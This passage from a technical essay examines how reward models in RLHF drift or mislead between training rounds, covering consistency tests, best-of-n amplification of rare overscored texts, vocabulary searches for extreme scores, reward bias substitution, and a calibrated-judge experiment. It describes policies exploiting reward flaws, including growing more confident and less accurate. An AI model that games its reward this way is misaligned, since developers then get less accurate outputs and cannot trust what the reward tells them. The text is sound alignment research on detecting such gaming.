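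An analysis of response features won't reveal whether the reward depends too little on the prompt. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, paired similar prompts that need different answers. For example, one prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and its twin asks for those in additive models. The researchers tested whether a reward model scores the right answer to a prompt above the answer to its twin. Reward models with 7 billion parameters, trained in the usual way, succeeded 53.6% of the time, close to chance, while people succeeded 82.8% of the time. Those models are old, but the test is easy to repeat in every round.

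A developer can detect more changes by estimating the weights separately for each kind of prompt and by adding nonlinear terms and interactions to the model, but the amount of data limits both methods. Dividing 4,000 responses among ten tasks, five languages and four conversation lengths leaves 20 in each group, too few to measure a change in the weight on flattery. The developer therefore has to choose which contexts to examine and can miss a change in any other.

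### Policy training makes rare faults common

Ordinary test theory assumes that a test doesn't change the people who take it. Students prepare for exams, but an exam board doesn't score thousands of attempts by each student and reinforce whatever earned the most marks. Policy training does roughly that, so how often a fault appears in an anchor set is a poor guide to how often it will appear after training.

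Suppose 1 response in 1,000 in the anchor set is a kind of text that the new reward model overscores by 3 standard deviations. That response raises the anchor mean by 3/1,000, or 0.003 standard deviations. The standard error of the mean of 1,000 responses is about 0.032, so the effect is far too small to notice. The developer then samples 1,000 responses to one prompt from a policy that writes such text equally rarely, and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that the sample includes at least one overscored text is

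1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

An overscored text among the samples isn't always selected, because the best of 1,000 ordinary responses also scores very high. If scores are normally distributed and the overscored texts are otherwise typical, one of them has the highest score about a third of the time, so a fault in 0.1% of responses becomes a fault in about 33% of the selected ones. The danger depends on how strongly the developer optimises, since with ten samples per prompt the chance of including such a text is only 1%.

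Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because the best policy multiplies the starting odds between two responses by exp(gap/β), where gap is the difference in their rewards and β is the penalty's strength. If one standard deviation equals one unit of reward, the overscored text rises from 0.1% of responses to about 2% when β is 1, and to about 29% when β is 0.5. This amplification may be one reason a policy can win more often under its reward model while users engage less, as happened with version 12 of CharacterFlywheel.

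### Searching for the highest and lowest scores

Averages can't reliably reveal these texts, but a developer can search for them directly. Christian and colleagues (2025) used the same question about the greatest thing ever and scored every token in each reward model's vocabulary as an answer. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 of them. The search therefore covers every possible one-token answer to that question.

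Two reward models from the same developer gave their highest and lowest scores to very different words and fragments. The one built on Gemma scored words such as "love", "felicity" and "sonder" highest, and slurs and words for violence lowest. The one built on Llama had "freedom" at the top and mostly fragments of code at the bottom. Both also gave some of their lowest scores to ordinary words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of safety training data.

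Longer texts are too numerous to score one by one, so the researchers used an algorithm that starts from a string and repeatedly replaces tokens, guided by the network's estimate of which changes will raise or lower the score. On the Gemma model, the highest-scoring single token had a reward of 4.6. The algorithm found that "LIFE." preceded by formatting marks had a reward of 9.4. The difference is about 3.5 times the standard deviation of all single-token scores. Many of the other high-scoring strings were ungrammatical.

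The ten models included two successive versions of a reward model from the developer Skywork. From the first version to the second, the average token score rose from −30.4 to −9.3 and the standard deviation fell from 3.5 to 1.0. Adding a constant to the scores and rescaling them could produce both changes. But skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, also fell from 0.88 to 0.07, which neither operation could cause. A few tokens scored far above the rest in the first version, while the second version's distribution was nearly symmetrical. Without copies trained from different seeds, we can't tell whether the new training data caused the change.

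To compare two rounds, a developer could run the search on each reward model, score all the texts it finds with both models, and have people read those on which the models disagree most. This might reveal a fault that nobody had thought to list. It can also produce false alarms, because the policy may never write the strange strings the search finds. Christian and colleagues note that they studied reward models in isolation, without the starting policy and the penalty that limit what a trained policy writes. The search can also miss fluent, plausible texts that a policy would learn to write during training, so the developer also needs to examine what the policy writes after training.

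### Reward bias substitution

When a developer reduces the reward for one unwanted feature, the policy can start exploiting a related one instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Their analysis concerns deliberate corrections, such as a length penalty, but retraining on new preferences can have the same effect if the new annotators care less about length.

A correction to the reward may work perfectly on the responses used to test it, because the developer designed it using those responses. It may still have an unexpected effect on the responses the policy writes after training on the corrected reward.

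Their central theorem states that test responses alone can't show whether a correction has succeeded. The proof uses a simple setting in which features are normally distributed and the reward is a weighted sum of them. In that setting, if the features have a standard deviation of 1, removing a weight of w on length changes the optimised policy's average on any other feature by

−wρ/β

where ρ is the correlation between length and the other feature in the starting policy's responses. Suppose w and β are both 1, and true quality is just correctness. Four starting policies could then have these results, although the reward model, the correction and the test responses are the same in every row:

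| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | Success, with a new bias |
| −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 | −0.2 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, long responses tend to be less confident and more often correct. Once length no longer earns a reward, the policy writes shorter, more confident and less accurate responses. Any measure computed from the test responses has the same value in all four cases, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test response.

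The theorem applies when the test responses come from somewhere other than the starting policy, as they do in public benchmarks. In this simple example, a developer who sampled from its own policy could measure the correlations and predict the outcome. With a real reward model, the developer would have to weight each sampled response by exp(reward/β) to make that prediction. The estimate would depend mostly on a few rare, high-scoring responses, which the sample might not include.

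Lamparth and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model for 600 steps, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four seeds.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
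| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that benchmark would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty probably caused both changes. But the experiment doesn't show that higher confidence caused the loss of accuracy. A strong penalty might lower accuracy by discouraging useful reasoning, and separately raise confidence by discouraging hedges, which take up space.

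Other features can also occur together. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Penalising length might therefore encourage flattery, although the training experiment found no clear change in flattery.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model on the outputs that optimisation produces. They say the developer should use it to choose the best of many samples, or briefly train a policy against it, with at least two starting policies from different model families. The developer should then report changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting reward models reported enough to show that the correction had worked. Twelve found that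 quality improved after optimisation but didn't report what happened to the other features.

A developer could briefly train the same starting policy against the reward model from each of two rounds and compare the results. A second theorem shows that this is enough to classify the outcome if the developer can measure true quality and has listed the relevant unwanted features, but these conditions are hard to meet. If the policy has started to exploit an unlisted feature, the developer could still mistake the result for a clean success. A short training run may also end before a rare text becomes common.

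### A reward that stayed close to the truth

Optimisation doesn't always make the reward diverge from the truth. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, using a much larger language model as the judge. The judge estimated the probability that each final answer was correct, without seeing the answer key. If such estimates are calibrated, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 should be correct.

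To achieve this, the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. They then adjusted the averaged probability p with a formula they had fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other language models:

reward = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a × log[p / (1 − p)] + b))]

With the fitted values a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. The values of a and b stayed fixed throughout training.

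The policy's 25,600 training answers were checked against an answer key that had no influence on this training run. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the actual accuracy, so the judge slightly underrated the answers on average, and the gap didn't widen as the policy learned. On separate test problems, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training on the answer key itself and 72.8% after training with random rewards.

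Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average gap, so the researchers also grouped the answers by predicted probability and compared each group's predictions with its actual accuracy. The average difference was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that was built on the same base network but used ordinary next-word probabilities. This is good evidence that a reward can stay informative while a policy trains against it.

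Checkable answers make that easier. The judge answers one narrow question whose meaning doesn't change during training. The answer key also provides an outside criterion for every response, so the researchers could see whether the reward was diverging from correctness. The key also helped explain why answers got longer. The policy's answers grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average, which could have meant that the judge rewarded length. But answers grew to 1,049 tokens when the policy trained on the answer key, so longer reasoning was probably useful. A developer training for helpfulness has no such key, and the human ratings that would replace it can drift or share the reward model's faults.

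The study uses one small policy, a judge built by the researchers' own company and, for the main comparison, a single training run. It tests one fixed judge, not a series of retrained ones. In a further run on problems that the policy usually failed, the judge's average estimated probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but the true accuracy was 0.17. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10%, so the policy hadn't learned to fool it. The adjustment didn't suit a set in which 83% of the answers were wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting it with about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. Code also needed its own adjustment. When the judge's raw estimate gave code answers more than a 90% chance of being correct, only 74% of them were.
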